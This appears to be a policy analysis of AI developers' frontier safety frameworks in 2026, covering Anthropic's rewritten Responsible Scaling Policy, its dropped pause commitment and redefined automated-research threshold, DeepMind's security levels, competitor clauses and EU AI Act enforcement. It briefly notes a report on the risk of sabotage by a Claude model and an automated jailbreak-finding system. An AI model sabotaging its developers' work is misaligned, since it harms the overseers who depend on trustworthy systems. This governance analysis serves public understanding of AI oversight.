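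Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely. Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that every competitor is careful. It usually can't see inside other companies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research, so the ability to help design new biological weapons would not trigger them.

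The new policy is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models to argue that its marginal risk is low, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and executives cannot waive this requirement. Under version 2.2, the board and the trust received such decisions but had no vote. Where the overall risk from AI is high, Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The old exception also required the company to be open and to lobby.

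Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in its first five months. Version 3.1 (April) clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand an outside review of a risk report and required it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed one internal check, so that fully unredacted risk reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

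### Anthropic's reasons, and the doubts

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while careless developers continued, it said, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

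When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it added two lessons. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, ASL-3 had proved affordable, but RAND considers its own highest security level, SL5, impossible at present and likely to need help from governments.

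Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause. Events in early 2026 show how this could matter. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. It also removed the requirement to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, although it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues.

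Holden Karnofsky, who had written the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2 did contain that warning, but the exception in version 1.0 was much narrower.

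Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, but became more positive. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would never cause the alarm that a pause would. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They added that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

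Their argument for honesty is persuasive about promises that nobody could keep, such as security against the most capable states, but weaker about the promise to pause. A company can always stop training a model, but Anthropic doubted that stopping would help. It could have kept the old rule and used its exception when a careless rival appeared, and outsiders would have known when that happened.

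In place of the old promises, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The old policy had nothing this specific about future work. However, Anthropic sets the goals and decides whether it has met them, and Williams and Freund thought the new system still relied too much on such self-assessment.

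### The research threshold, redefined and then met

The threshold for automated research matters most in the new policy because it defines the "highly capable" models that can require Anthropic to delay. A company reaches it either when its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of the second case, computation and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so progress is normally ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

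Anthropic reworded this threshold twice. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling the pace. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, since ninefold is two years of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9). But this does not count, because progress is no faster than before.

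The change makes the threshold harder to reach, since the pace must now be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

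On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. That rule is sensible, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but Anthropic has not published the forecasts, so outsiders cannot judge them.

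Under version 2.2, a model that could accelerate AI development this much would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must take the measures in the last row of its own plan, and SL4 is a recommendation. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold depended on what a particular model could do, while a forecast can be enough to meet the new one. Still, Anthropic raised the minimum security requirement for this danger in March 2025, then withdrew it before having to meet it.

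It is unclear whether the rest of the policy now applies. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, but it can argue that it does not have such a model yet. Its promise to delay if it is clearly ahead also covers a model it "will imminently develop". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor was close. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

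### Google DeepMind goes back up a step

Google DeepMind changed less. Version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, recommends a "2+" security level for misuse, which covers roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. It therefore appears to restore much of what the company gave up when it adopted SL2 in February 2025, but it did not bring back the fixed testing schedule.

### The competitor clauses, so far unused

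No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by December 2026. OpenAI had the most obvious opportunity with Astra, but in its announcements it argued that its own safeguards were sufficient and did not mention anyone else's. This is consistent with the clause, which requires another developer to have a comparably dangerous model with worse protection, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI itself had rated Critical. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using its exception.

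The absence of an announcement is good evidence only when a company promised to make one. OpenAI promised an announcement for its clause, but not for the baseline risk it weighs before an ordinary launch. Google DeepMind did not promise one at all. Either company could therefore have taken its competitors into account without readers noticing.

### Enforcement in Europe since August

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. The effect on published frameworks is hard to see so far, since Anthropic's latest version dates from July and OpenAI's from April 2025. Companies adapted to the EU code most clearly before the Commission gained these powers, in Google DeepMind's two revisions and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May.

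The Commission's powers matter more for promises that companies have since dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU code, under which a company may not continue developing or selling a model until it finds the risk acceptable. Anthropic could remove a similar rule from its voluntary policy, but the code's rule binds it as long as it remains a signatory, and the Commission can now ask how it decided what was acceptable. OpenAI admitted in August that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which also looks like grounds for the early review that the code requires. Such a review may already have taken place, since the public might not see the result.
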